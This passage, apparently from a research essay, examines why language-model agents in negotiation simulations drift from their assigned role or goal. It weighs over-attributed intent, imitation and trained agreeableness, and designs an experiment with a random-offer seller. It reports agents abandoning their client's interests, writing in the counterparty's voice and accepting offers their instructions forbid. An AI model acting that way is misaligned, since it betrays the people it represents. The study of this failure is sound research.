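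In a separate test, agents revised their profiles more often and earlier when they needed less memory before a revision. Five of 25 agents changed their profiles at the lowest threshold, compared with one at the highest.

The agent can still see its original profile when it makes these revisions, so they are not failures of self-tracking. They may not be failures of goal retention either, unless the agent's actions change along with its description of itself. Researchers could check this because the instrument records actions as well as profiles. To link a revision to a misread partner, they would also need to measure what agents believe about each other.

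### Rival explanations

An agent could lose its role or goal by inferring a purpose that its partner does not have, and then serving that purpose instead of its own. Language models forecast some opponents' moves poorly, which makes the first step somewhat plausible. The second step needs a separate cause, because believing that a partner wants something does not make an agent want it too. Self Other-Modeling blocks this step by using separate inputs for the agent's own goal and its estimate of its partner's goal.

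None of these experiments shows that the two steps occur. Shekkizhar and colleagues' sellers were trying to sell, so a customer agent that saw a purpose in their messages was right. The researchers did not measure what the agents believed about their partners, but they did examine some agents' written reasoning. One customer agent wrote that "the user wants me to book a hotel room". "The user" could equally mean the agent's own client or the hotel. If it meant the hotel, the agent had attributed its client's wish to its partner.

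Imitation of the context is a simpler explanation. Language models learn to continue text, so an agent may repeat patterns in its history regardless of what it infers about whoever produced them. This fits the inherited drift and the copied reminder. It fits the purchasing agent less well, because that agent wrote a sales offer when the supplier had made none, although it might have been imitating sales offers from its training data.

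Agents may also lose their role because they were trained to be agreeable. Developers train models to help people, usually as an assistant or a member of staff. A model that plays a customer has to take the opposite role, and may slip back into serving. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that customer agents echoed more than sellers did, as expected if this training is the cause. If agents were only imitating their partners, sellers would copy customers about as often.

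Some researchers attribute drift to the length of the interaction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, perhaps because the instructions influenced the models less as the conversation grew. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested a version of this idea in the stock-trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later used. They replaced the agent's earlier activity with a single message of equal length that repeated one token (a word or piece of a word). They concluded that distance from the instructions was not a significant factor in the drift, and the content of the history seems to have mattered more.

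### A test with a random partner

The partner that repeated a single token had no purpose, but it also gave the agent no sentences to copy and no requests to try to satisfy. A test of over-attribution should use a partner that has no purpose but still produces sentences and requests.

Suppose a language model plays a customer who is booking a hotel room, and the seller is a program that sends ten messages. Each message uses the same sentence, written as if from the hotel, with a room, a price and some extras filled in. The program chooses these terms to earn as much as it can in one condition, and draws them at random from the same range in the other. The conversations have the same length and form, and differ only in whether the offers follow a plan.

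The experimenter needs two measurements after every message:

- **The attributed goal.** How probable does the agent think it is that the seller is maximising revenue, pursuing some other goal or choosing at random? If the instructions state that half of all sellers choose at random, the experimenter can work out the correct probability by Bayes' rule and compare the agent's answer with it.
- **The agent's own role and goal.** Whom does the agent think it represents, and what is it trying to get? The experimenter should also check whether it writes in the seller's voice and accepts offers that its own instructions tell it to refuse.

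The experimenter should ask the questions in a copy of the conversation and let the original continue without them. Otherwise the questions would act as reminders, and Shekkizhar and colleagues' results suggest that stating its role helps an agent keep it.

If customers lost their role equally often with both sellers, either imitation or agreeableness could explain it, because the random seller uses the same wording and makes the same requests. To separate the explanations, the experimenter would also have to change other things, one at a time. The table shows how role or goal loss with the random seller would respond to these changes under each explanation alone.

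| Change | Over-attributed intent | Imitation of the context | Trained agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that this seller's offers are random | Falls | Stays the same | Changes little |
| Put the offers in a plain list instead of a hotel's voice | Changes little | Falls | Changes little |
| Remove the request to book from each message | Changes little | Changes little | Falls |
| Have the agent play the seller and the program the customer | Changes little | Changes little | Falls |

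The most direct test is to tell the agent that the seller is a random program, because this changes the agent's belief without changing the seller's messages. If the agent then stops attributing a goal to the seller and returns to its own, over-attribution was probably part of the cause, but if it still talks like a hotel clerk after it stops, over-attribution was not. The agent might also recover its goal because it cares less about pleasing a random program, so the experimenter would need the result from the condition without requests to interpret a recovery.

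Such a test would need about 300 conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of role loss from 30% to 20%. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran at least ten conversations for each configuration, enough to show that echoing is common but too few to separate its causes within any one configuration.
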